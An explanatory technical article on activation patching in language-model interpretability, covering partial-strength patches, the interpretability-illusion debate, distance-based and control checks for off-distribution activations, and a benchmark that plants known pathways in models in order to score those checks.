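If z is zero or negative at both α = 0 and α = 1, it is zero or negative at every α in between, so a ReLU unit outputs zero throughout. In the mixture of B1 and A1, for example, the input to unit 3 rises from −1 to 0, so the unit's output stays at zero.

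With GELU the protection is only approximate, because GELU is not exactly zero for negative inputs. Its output dips to about −0.17 when the input is near −0.75. A unit whose input moves from −4 to 0 outputs almost zero at both ends but not in between.

Deeper units can be inactive at both ends of a patch but active in between, because their inputs have already passed through nonlinear layers. As an invented example, suppose a number x is −1 in the target and 1 in the source. Two early units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a deeper unit subtracts both from 0.5 and applies another ReLU. Its input is −0.5 at both ends and 0.5 at the midpoint, so it is active between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. A full patch would leave this unit inactive, so any effect it has appears only at partial strength.

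In most transformers, the rescaling step before each MLP can produce the same result one layer earlier. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). After the vector is rescaled to length 1, a unit adds its two coordinates and subtracts 1.2. The unit's input is −0.2 at both the target and the source, so it is off at both. At the midpoint, the rescaled vector is about (0.71, 0.71), so the input is about 0.21 and the unit switches on.

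Above α = 1, the formula for z extrapolates instead of averaging, so an input that was rising towards zero can become positive. Unit 3 switched on this way in the mixture of B1 and A1.

The protection also disappears when a researcher patches only part of the vector, because the patched activation at α = 1 need not be natural. In Grant and colleagues' network, copying only h₁ from A1 into A2 gives (α, 1, 1, 0), and the input to unit 3 is α. Unit 3 is off for both A1 and A2, but it turns on as soon as α exceeds 0. Patching a single attention head carries the same risk.

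### A direction made of two unrelated parts

DAS and similar methods often patch a single trained direction. If v is the unit vector in that direction, a patch of strength α adds α(v · δ)v to the target activation. For the patch to work, the two runs must differ along v, and a change along v must affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that v can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions, each of which meets one. They call the result an interpretability illusion.

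One of these directions, d, is causally disconnected. The source and target differ along it, but no later layer responds to it. The other, m, is dormant. Later layers would respond to a change along it, but natural activations hardly vary in that direction. Let d and m be perpendicular and of length 1, and let

v = (d + m)/√2

Because the source and target are equal along m, m · δ is zero and v · δ equals (d · δ)/√2. The patch therefore adds

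½α(d · δ)(d + m)

The patch changes the activation along both d and m, but only the change along m can affect the output, because no later layer responds to d. The difference along d sets the size of that change, since there is no difference along m to copy. Patching along either direction alone would therefore do nothing. If v makes an angle φ with d, the change along m is proportional to cos φ sin φ, which is greatest at 45 degrees, so the strongest illusory direction has equal parts of d and m.

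The toy network in Makelov and colleagues' paper maps an input x to the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Let x be 1 in the target run and 5 in the source run. Patching h₃ at strength α gives (1, 0, 1 + 4α). Patching at the same strength along the illusory direction, halfway between h₁ and h₂, gives (1 + 2α, 2α, 1). The output is 1 + 4α in both cases, so the two response curves are again identical.

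The size of the change does not reveal an illusory patch either. In the toy network, a full illusory patch moves the hidden activation by (2, 2, 0), half the length of δ. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of trained subspace interventions, gives the general reason, which is that an edit along a single direction is never longer than δ. The study concludes that a trained patch can activate a dormant pathway without exceeding the scale of natural activations.

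### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a trained model, GPT-2 small, using the name task. The opening clause names Mary and John, the next clause repeats "John", and the model should answer "Mary". According to an earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The analysis found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

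Makelov and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. "Mary" is the right answer to both, so a patch that transfers only the position signal should make the model answer "John". They trained one DAS direction on the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another on the residual stream after that layer.

The MLP's 3,072 hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lies in these dimensions and patched along the remainder. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so they instead removed the part that does not affect the queries of the three main heads that copy the name.

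| Full patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part took away most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual direction's. The disconnected part of the MLP direction had a length of 0.65 and the rest 0.75, close to the equal split that the algebra predicts. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so the training prompts alone cannot explain the result. With 100 trained dimensions instead of one, the MLP patch changed 13 per cent of answers and reduced the logit difference by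 62 per cent. A reduction of 100 per cent would leave the model with no preference between the names.

A control with random weights is stronger evidence that we can infer little from these directions about what the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues gave an MLP random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the same norm as the real MLP's, and trained a direction on its hidden activations. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction trained on the real MLP. Finding a successful direction in the layer-8 MLP is therefore no evidence that the MLP takes part in the task.

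Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal as input, so its hidden activations differ between the prompts, and some of this difference lies in dimensions that the output matrix discards. Because the output matrix can write in every direction of the residual stream, some pattern of hidden activations would reproduce the signal that later heads respond to. Combining this pattern with the discarded difference gives an illusory direction, even if the MLP does nothing useful with the signal.

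The table gives the effects of full patches, but a sweep over α would probably not expose the illusion. The hidden activations reach the residual stream through a linear map, so a patch of strength α adds α times a fixed vector to it. Any bend in the response curve comes from later layers, which would respond the same way if an attention head had added the same vector.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. They trained directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the directions' disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation. They also connected the illusion to ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact with a small change to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention on one direction closely matched the effect of ROME's edits. Without its disconnected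 part, the intervention scored below 0.001 out of a maximum of 1 for installing the new fact.

This could explain why, as Hase and colleagues had observed, ROME can rewrite a fact in layers where causal tracing does not locate it. A successful edit does not show that the layer originally stored the fact, because the edit may have worked through a dormant pathway. Using such a pathway is not a fault in itself, since an edit is meant to change the model.

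### Objections to the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept that this geometry is common but object to calling it an illusion. They argue that inputs cause natural activations to vary even in directions that later layers do not use. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, and they say it is not an illusion just because removing that part loses some of the effect.

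Wu and colleagues illustrate this with h₃, the direction in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues treat as correct. The part of h₃ that affects the output is the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch with this vector, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 20 per cent of the effect remains. By this test, the correct direction would count as an illusion.

That calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. In the toy network, however, the correct and illusory directions both keep their full effect after rescaling, because the output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer and both shortened vectors point along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the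 correct one. The test therefore cannot pick out the illusory direction in this network with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion but not their remark about rescaling. The GPT-2 result does not have this problem, because the MLP's output depends on 768 directions instead of one.

The toy example also shows that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A full illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), while the natural source activation is (5, 0, 5). The difference is (−2, 2, −4), which the output weights map to zero. By Grant and colleagues' definition, this divergence is harmless to a claim about the value that the hidden layer transmits, but pernicious to a claim about which units transmit it, because the whole change in output comes from h₂, which is always zero on natural inputs.

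Wu and colleagues would object that the units have no special status. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates gives a network that behaves the same, but in which the supposedly illusory direction carries the input. Makelov and colleagues also show this and agree that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. They reply that in a transformer the corresponding rotation would mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, although attention heads and MLPs appear to do different jobs. They acknowledge that this defence assumes components are meaningful units of explanation.

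They also consider whether the layer-8 MLP contains two real position signals that cancel. Patching the whole MLP would then have no effect, but patching one direction would separate the signals. They think this unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in every MLP where such a direction exists, and because random weights produce the same result.

The experimental objections are only partly convincing. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that changes 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a large percentage fall in logit difference can reflect a very small change, since lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50 per cent. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7 per cent reduces those odds to about 6.5 to 1. That is a substantial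 change for one component in a task where several heads supply the signal, even if it seldom changes the answer.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, so it is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

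Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues about where GPT-2 small carries the position signal. They repeated the experiment, and DAS changed the answer as predicted in 4 per cent of cases when applied to the layer-8 MLP's hidden activations, 48 per cent for that layer's attention output and about 70 per cent for the residual stream after it. But Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an illusion that DAS can produce, while Wu and colleagues call it an artefact of how the direction was trained and evaluated.

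### The dispute since 2024

Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, is also an author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Later researchers have mostly treated the illusion as a risk to avoid when designing methods. For example, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary independently, rather than those with the largest patching effect, and patches them in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues had recommended.

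The definition of an illusion remains unsettled. *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out both positions and describes a related failure, which it classes as a form of pernicious divergence, in which a trained alignment links a direction that distinguishes inputs to another that steers the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual vector, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. The rest of δ may push the output the other way, which would explain the difference without an illusion. A larger effect from a part than from the whole therefore cannot identify an illusion by itself.

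How often the problem occurs in practice is also uncertain. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mainly tests detection methods on models with planted pathways, but it also examines unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the unmodified models, successful interventions almost never relied on individual units working outside their usual range. However, a search for unusual units could miss a dormant direction made up of ordinary ones. In the example with cancelling coordinates, h₁ and h₂ both vary on natural inputs, but their difference is always zero.

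## Checks that researchers use against off-distribution artefacts

Researchers cannot trace every route through a trained language model by hand, as they can in the small networks above, so they use indirect checks. They choose replacements that resemble natural activations, run control patches, measure how unusual the patched activation is, or move it closer to natural ones. A patch can pass any of these checks and still act through a hidden pathway.

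### How far ordinary interventions stray

Grant and colleagues examined three common interventions. They added mean-difference vectors to activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in 100 contexts and at four token positions, and averaged the results over all layers. They also replaced 2,000 activations at layer 25 of the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third intervention was distributed alignment search (DAS), for which they took 1,000 patched activations from an earlier experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

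They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must travel to coincide with the other set. For two sets of N activations it is

EMD = min over pairings π of (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥ_π(i)‖

Suppose the natural activations are the numbers 0 and 10. A patch that moves them to 1 and 12 gives a distance of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. A patch that swaps them moves each by 10 but gives a distance of 0, because both values still occur once.

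Grant and colleagues used the distance between two samples of natural activations as a baseline, since even natural samples differ a little. All three interventions exceeded it, although methods of this kind often produce the expected behaviour. The distances don't show which method moves activations furthest from the natural ones, because they were measured at different layers and in two models, and activation lengths vary between layers. The measure also averages over the whole set, so one activation displaced by 50 among 1,000 unchanged ones adds at most 0.05 to the distance.

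### What to insert

The choice of replacement affects how far a patched output is from the values the model naturally produces. Suppose an attention head outputs (4, 3) on half of all prompts and (4, −3) on the rest. Setting the output to zero puts it 5 away from both natural values. Using the mean output, (4, 0), puts it 3 away from both. Copying the output from another prompt always gives a natural value.

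In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models (which score answers during the training of other models), Nadaf (2026) describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. That is probably right for most head outputs, but many ReLU neurons and sparse-autoencoder features are zero on most inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for them. Partial zero ablation multiplies the activation by 1 − α, which can produce a misleading curve. For example, if a researcher shrinks the whole residual vector, the next block rescales it and receives almost the same input at every α below 1.

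Mean ablation keeps the component's average output and removes everything that varies between prompts. The mean is usually shorter than the individual outputs. If many vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25, their mean has half that length.

Gaussian noise does not reflect how coordinates normally vary together. Zhang and Nanda saw unusual attention patterns after adding noise, which is a reason to prefer a matched prompt that differs from the target prompt only in the information under study.

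A matched prompt also keeps the tokens aligned. Nadaf patched activations position by position between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. The two runs are identical over the shared question, so any effect must come from the answers, where the words at each position generally differ. For one pair in the Skywork reward model, patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.3 units, while the rewards for preferred and rejected answers in that category differed by only 6.4 on average. The large effect may come from replacing the MLP outputs for some words with those for unrelated words.

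Matching has a cost, which is that the patch can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. Resampling draws the replacement from a random prompt instead and averages the effect over many draws. It preserves the natural distribution of the component's output c but breaks its link with the rest of the stream, r. Natural runs follow the joint distribution p(c, r), while resampled runs follow p(c)p(r). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

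Σ p(c, r) log [p(c, r) / (p(c)p(r))]

which is the mutual information between c and r. It is zero only if they are independent, so resampling strays most for the components most closely tied to the rest of the model.

In causal scrubbing, the researcher hypothesises which features of the prompt a component's output depends on, then replaces that output with the component's output on another prompt, chosen at random from those that share these features. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should preserve the model's behaviour. Grant and colleagues count causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately introduce divergent activations to test a proposed circuit.

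The method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* inserts the constant that does the least damage on average:

c* = argmin_c E[loss when the component always outputs c]

c* is the constant that gives the lowest loss, so it does no more damage than zero or the mean. Using it therefore removes the part of the measured damage that comes from a badly chosen constant. But c* may lie far from any natural output, and it could lower the loss through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

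### Controls on the donor, the component and the target

Control patches test whether an effect depends on the information that the researcher meant to insert. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses several on Gemma 2-2B. The model has to complete a three-token pattern whose last token repeats either the first token (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). Given ten examples of the rule, it is right 99 per cent of the time. Without examples, the prompt does not indicate which rule applies.

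Wessel copied the outputs of 16 heads from a ten-example prompt into one without examples. In a separate experiment, Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 heads, multiplied the sum by 25 and added the resulting "function vector" at layer 12.

| Intervention on a prompt without examples | Accuracy on the ABA rule |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Patch 16 selected heads | 56% |
| Patch random other heads | under 1% |
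| Add the function vector | 86% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 0.5% |
| Add the function vector, with the heads that retrieve the answer set to zero | 13% |

Random heads and random vectors had almost no effect, so general disruption can't explain the gains. Another check changed the donor's rule. On the same prompt, the model gave the first token after a patch from an ABA donor and the second after a patch from an ABB donor, so the patch didn't merely trigger a default answer.

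Wessel also used donors that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. If the patched heads carry an abstract rule, the effect should persist. It did in Llama 3.1-8B, where patching only the heads thought to carry the rule gave 36 per cent accuracy with unrelated tokens and 39 per cent with matching ones. In Gemma, donors with unrelated tokens preserved 73 per cent of the gain, so its heads seem to carry some token-specific information too.

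None of these controls tests whether the model would normally produce the patched activations. The prompt without examples does not specify a rule, so the patch adds rule information to a residual stream that would not normally contain it. The function vector is also 25 times the combined average output of the heads it came from. A random vector of equal length is unlikely to point along a dormant direction that gives the right answer, so that control would probably not reveal one. Even the last row of the table is hard to interpret, because setting heads to zero may disrupt the model.

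The size of the change matters when choosing a control, because a random head may write a much smaller change into the residual stream than the selected head does, and would then have a smaller effect at any site. Matching the lengths of the changes removes this difference, but their directions can still differ. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compared two versions of each patch on 504 inputs, one of them built with the autoencoder's usual encoder. The median cosine similarity between the two was 0.834, and the median difference between them was 0.576 times the length of the encoder's patch. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.834), or 0.576, times their length. The two patches in a typical pair therefore seem to have had nearly equal lengths but directions about 34 degrees apart.

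Another control is to insert the same activation into a prompt where it should make no difference. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking and overlook that the car has to be there. Li and colleagues patched the last token's residual vector from a prompt that stated the requirement into two others, one in which the requirement was implicit and one in which it no longer applied.

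The researchers set the criterion for success in advance. The patch had to shift the log-odds between the right answer and the tempting wrong one by more than 1 nat where the requirement applied, and by no more than 1 nat in either direction where it did not. (A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) In Qwen3-14B the shift was +6.4 nats where the requirement applied and −0.84 where it did not. In GPT-OSS-20B the shift where the requirement applied was only −0.07 nats, although a simple classifier could predict with 88 per cent accuracy from the model's activations whether the requirement applied.

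Replacing the whole vector copies everything that the donor run has computed by that layer, possibly including a partly formed answer. The irrelevant prompts check for this, because a copied answer should have changed the results on them as well. Those results did shift by −0.84 nats, which is within the limit but more than halves the odds.

Fixing the threshold in advance stops a researcher from adjusting it to suit the result. The same rule should apply to the choice of α in a strength sweep. If each of eight strengths had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 34 per cent of sweeps would contain at least one. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring strengths usually give similar results, but reporting only the best α still exaggerates the evidence.

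### Distance from natural activations

Researchers can also measure how unusual a patched activation x is at the site itself. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from x to the closest activation in a reference set of natural ones, minᵢ ‖x − hᵢ‖. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the reference set:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

It measures the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so a step counts for more in a direction along which activations hardly vary. Local PCA finds the n natural activations closest to x, fits a flat surface through them and measures how far x lies from it:

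Π(x) = m + QQᵀ(x − m), distance = ‖x − Π(x)‖

Here m is the mean of the n neighbours, and the columns of Q are the r directions along which they vary most.

The first two measures miss some off-distribution activations, which matters for partial patches. As an idealised example, suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates that vary independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Activation | Mahalanobis distance | Typical distance to another natural activation |
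|---|---|---|
| Natural | 64 | 91 |
| Mixture of two at α = 0.5 | 45 | 78 |
| Mean of all activations | 0 | 64 |
| Mixture of two at α = 2 | 143 | 157 |

The halfway mixture and the mean appear more typical than a real activation on both measures. A check that flags only large distances would detect the overshoot at α = 2 but not the partial patch. Real activations are less regular than those in this calculation, but it shows why researchers should compare distances with those of held-out natural activations and treat unusually small distances as a warning too.

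Nadaf's library flags a patch when D exceeds 2, a threshold it describes as being in standard deviations. That would be reasonable for a single coordinate, since about 5 per cent of normally distributed values lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. With ten independent coordinates, 95 per cent of natural activations exceed the threshold. The two reward models that Nadaf studied have 4,096 coordinates, so the formula as printed would flag practically every activation. Σ is also difficult to estimate at this size, because the estimated matrix can't be inverted with fewer than 4,097 reference activations unless the researcher adjusts it.

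The library then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10 per cent of the original reward difference, and pernicious otherwise. If nearly every patch is flagged, nearly every patch with a noticeable effect is labelled pernicious. The library subtracts the share of pernicious components from 1 to get a reliability score, and warns when the score falls below 0.7. A model with 64 components, 20 of which really matter, would trigger the warning. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation and does not test it on patches whose route is known.

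Grant and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether divergence from natural activations is harmful. They project the patched activation onto the local PCA surface for the intended class and call the removed component v. They treat the divergence as harmless if v lies in the behavioural null space, meaning that adding v to natural activations leaves the output unchanged.

In their own three-unit network, the result depends heavily on how "output" is defined. When the two class-A activations are the neighbours, both patched activations again project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The table shows the effect of then adding v to A1 and A2, whose scores are normally 0.25 and 0.5.

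| Patched activation | v | Score of A1 + v | Score of A2 + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 + δ, which acts through the hidden unit | (0, 0, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| B2 + δ, which acts through a natural unit | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the output is the score, both patches fail the test because each changes at least one score. If the output is the predicted class, both pass because every score stays positive. Neither version of the test can be used to tell which patch used the hidden unit. Adding the class-B activations makes the test worse. B2 plus the second v has a score of 0.25 and becomes class A, so the test on predicted classes would reject only the patch that used a natural unit. Grant and colleagues warn that the procedure is approximate and may miss dormant changes. Experiments with known pathways are needed to measure how well distances detect artefacts in language models.

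### Keeping the patched activation natural

A researcher can also reduce the divergence instead of measuring it. Projection replaces the patched activation with a nearby point defined by natural activations, such as its nearest natural neighbour, a point on the local PCA surface or a weighted average of activations from the intended class.

If the effect disappears after projection, the divergence may have caused it. Projection can also remove the inserted information or change the strength of the patch. The strength that remains along δ is

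α_eff = (x_projected − h_target) · δ / ‖δ‖²

In the three-unit network, both patches start at α = 1. Projection changes the strength to 0.67 for B1 and 1.33 for B2. An unprojected patch of B1 at α = 0.67 also has a score of zero, so the lower strength could explain the lost effect just as well as the removal of divergence could. Researchers should therefore compare projected and unprojected patches at the same α_eff.

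A generative model trained on natural activations offers a more flexible kind of projection. Researchers can add noise to the patched activation and have the generative model remove it, which tends to move the activation towards common patterns. More noise allows a larger correction but erases more of the patch. The reconstruction also introduces its own errors, which changed many predictions in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment described earlier, so researchers should put unpatched activations through the same procedure as a control.

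For DAS, Grant and colleagues build the preference for natural activations into the training. They collect natural activations from inputs that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce, and average them to get a counterfactual latent vector, h_CL. The counterfactual latent loss penalises a patched activation ĥ for being far from this average or pointing in a different direction:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

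They add ε times this loss to the usual DAS loss, which rewards the predicted change in output. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the alignment that selects the subspace changes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the interventions.

They obtained more precise figures on synthetic data with ten classes defined by two features, applying the counterfactual latent loss only to the subspaces that carry those features. Training on behaviour alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the features and an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. Training on the latent loss alone gave 0.007 and 99.9 per cent. Two alignments can thus be almost equally accurate while one stays much closer to natural activations.

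Lower divergence also went with better accuracy on classes not used to fit the alignment. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in this accuracy. The effect was small, though, since at the fitted slope, reducing divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 corresponds to an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also came from only three kinds of training, so they are not 30 independent pieces of evidence.

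In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1) instead of the natural (5, 0, 5), and its distance term is 12. Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and a distance term of 8. Patching along h₁ and h₃ together reproduces the natural activation, so the term is 0. Minimising the loss therefore steers the search away from the dormant coordinate h₂, as intended, but towards a direction that includes the disconnected coordinate h₁. The loss would not settle the dispute over whether a faithful direction may have a disconnected part.

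The method needs labels for the variables and natural examples of each intended combination. Its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural. Grant and colleagues stress that reducing a divergence lowers but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

### A plan for a strength sweep

The plan below combines these checks and does not come from a single study. Before the main runs, the researcher chooses the site and the prompts, sets α = 1 as the main strength, and decides the smallest effect that will count. The source activation comes from a matched prompt.

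Researchers patch each prompt pair at α = 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 0.9, 1, 1.5 and 2, in both the noising and the denoising direction. They also run α = 0 to check the code, since this should reproduce the unpatched output. They can add more strengths where the curve is steepest.

The logit difference shows whether the preference between two answers changes, while the KL divergence from the source run's predictions shows whether the whole output moves closer to the source's. A patch that only weakens the old answer would change the logit difference more than the KL divergence.

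Four controls accompany the patch at every strength. In the Eiffel Tower example, the first could use a donor prompt about the Louvre, which should also produce "Paris". The second uses an unrelated donor, with δ rescaled to the same length, and should not produce "Paris". The third makes a change of equal length at a different component, and the fourth inserts the original patch into a prompt whose answer has nothing to do with the landmark. With ten strengths and two directions, the patch and its controls need 100 runs per prompt pair. Grant and colleagues advise testing for sensitivity to context, which is a reason to use varied prompts.

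The researcher reports each effect together with how far the patched activations are from natural ones, measured for both the component's output and the whole residual vector. If each distance is divided by the median distance for held-out natural activations, a value of 1 is typical of natural activations.

The shape of the response curve is weak evidence of how a model represents a concept when the intervention is close to the output. Nadaf added concept vectors to the Skywork reward model, found straight response curves from α = −2 to 2, and took them as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts linearly. But the library adds these vectors at the final layer by default, where only a rescaling and a weighted sum remain, so almost any direction would give a straight line over a short range. The six slopes were also proportional, to within about 5 per cent, to how closely each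 vector aligned with the weights in that sum.

The following invented results show three possible outcomes of a sweep. "Control" is the largest effect measured among the controls that should have none.

| Site | Measure | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Effect | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A | Control | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A | Relative distance | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| B | Effect | 0 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
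| B | Control | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B | Relative distance | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| C | Effect | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C | Control | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | Relative distance | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

At site A, a full patch has a large, specific effect, and the patched activation is at an ordinary distance from the model's usual activations. This is good evidence that inserting the information at this site can change the answer. An illusory direction could give similar measurements, so a claim that the model itself uses this route also needs evidence about which later units carry the effect.

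At site B, the effect appears only when the patch overshoots the source (α > 1). Other components may compensate for a weaker patch, or the overshoot may activate a hidden pathway. Patching site B together with the suspected backup components at α = 1 would help distinguish these explanations. If the effect then appears, compensation is the more likely explanation.

At site C, the controls produce nearly the same effect as the patch at every strength. Only about 0.05 is specific to the intended information, so the full-strength effect of 0.55 comes mostly from disruption. The researcher should look for a better-matched source prompt before drawing any conclusion about the site.

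## A test of the checks on models with planted pathways

To measure how well a check detects hidden pathways, a researcher needs interventions whose route is already known. Ordinary language models don't provide these, because a right answer doesn't show which route the patch took to produce it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They can switch these pathways off, so they know how much each intervention depends on them.

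### Planting a pathway

The benchmark has two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the gender task, the model continues a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The source and target prompts differ only in the gender or number of the subject noun. An intervention succeeds if it makes the model prefer the source prompt's answer.

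Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream at the subject noun or at the final token. Two or four layers later, at the final token, they planted 24 units. Each one reads the rescaled input x of that layer's MLP along a direction u and computes

ReLU(u · x − b)

The threshold b is 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest value that u · x takes on any benchmark prompt. The unit outputs zero on all of these prompts, so adding it doesn't change the model's answers to them. Suppose the highest value of u · x on the benchmark is 3.0, its standard deviation is 0.5, and b is 3.2. An intervention that raises u · x to 3.7 then exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation. Liu and Chen scaled the units so that exceeding it by this much changes the logit difference by about 3.

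Half of the directions u are among those along which x varies most, so an intervention can reach the threshold by moving x too far along a direction in which it already varies. Some of the units with these directions reinforce the answer that their direction already favours, so they push an overshoot towards "she" further the same way. The other half are directions along which x hardly varies, like the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

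The benchmark has four families of pathway, which differ in where the planted signal goes.

| Family | Where the signal goes | Visible in a single unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly towards an output token | Yes, a unit that is normally zero becomes active |
| Hijack | One existing MLP neuron | Yes, the neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Yes, neurons leave their natural ranges |
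| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range | No, only the combination of values is unnatural |

For every intervention, Liu and Chen measured the logit difference with the pathways on (LD) and off (LD_off), and used the two values to define two labels. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the planted pathways supply more than half of the margin in favour of the model's answer:

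sign(LD) × (LD − LD_off) > |LD| / 2

An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeds with the pathways on but the answer flips when they are off. Suppose LD is 4 in favour of the intended answer with the pathways on, and LD_off is 1.5. The pathways supply 2.5 of the 4, so the intervention is pathway-dominated, but it is not a wrong-mechanism success because the answer stays the same without them.

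### The interventions and their strengths

In the main runs, each configuration (a combination of model, task, site, pathway family and random seed) had 1,500 interventions, split equally among seven groups. The first group used full patches. The next two used mean-difference vectors, with α drawn evenly from 0.1 to 5 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The fourth used a DAS direction trained on the unmodified model and scaled the change by a factor between 0.2 and 4. The fifth mixed a DAS direction with a random natural one.

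For the remaining two groups, Liu and Chen trained DAS directions with the planted pathways present. In one group, training could use any direction. In the other, which they call restricted DAS, training excluded the 32 directions along which the site's activations vary most and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. Restricted DAS is a deliberate search for illusions, because if the excluded directions carry the real signal, any direction that succeeds must rely on something else.

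Most of the strengths drawn are above 1, so they overshoot. The share is about four fifths in the wider mean-difference range and in the DAS range, and two thirds in the narrower mean-difference range. Liu and Chen pool all the strengths, so we cannot tell from their scores whether a half-strength patch is more or less likely than a full one to use a planted pathway. They saved the results of individual interventions, so a breakdown by strength may not need new runs.

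### Scoring a check

Liu and Chen score each check by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right-mechanism success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 3, and three right-mechanism successes score 4, 2 and 1. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

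An AUROC of 1 means the check separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is what random scores would give. Below 0.5, the check tends to give higher scores to the wrong group. The AUROC measures only how well the check ranks interventions, so a researcher still has to choose the score above which to distrust one.

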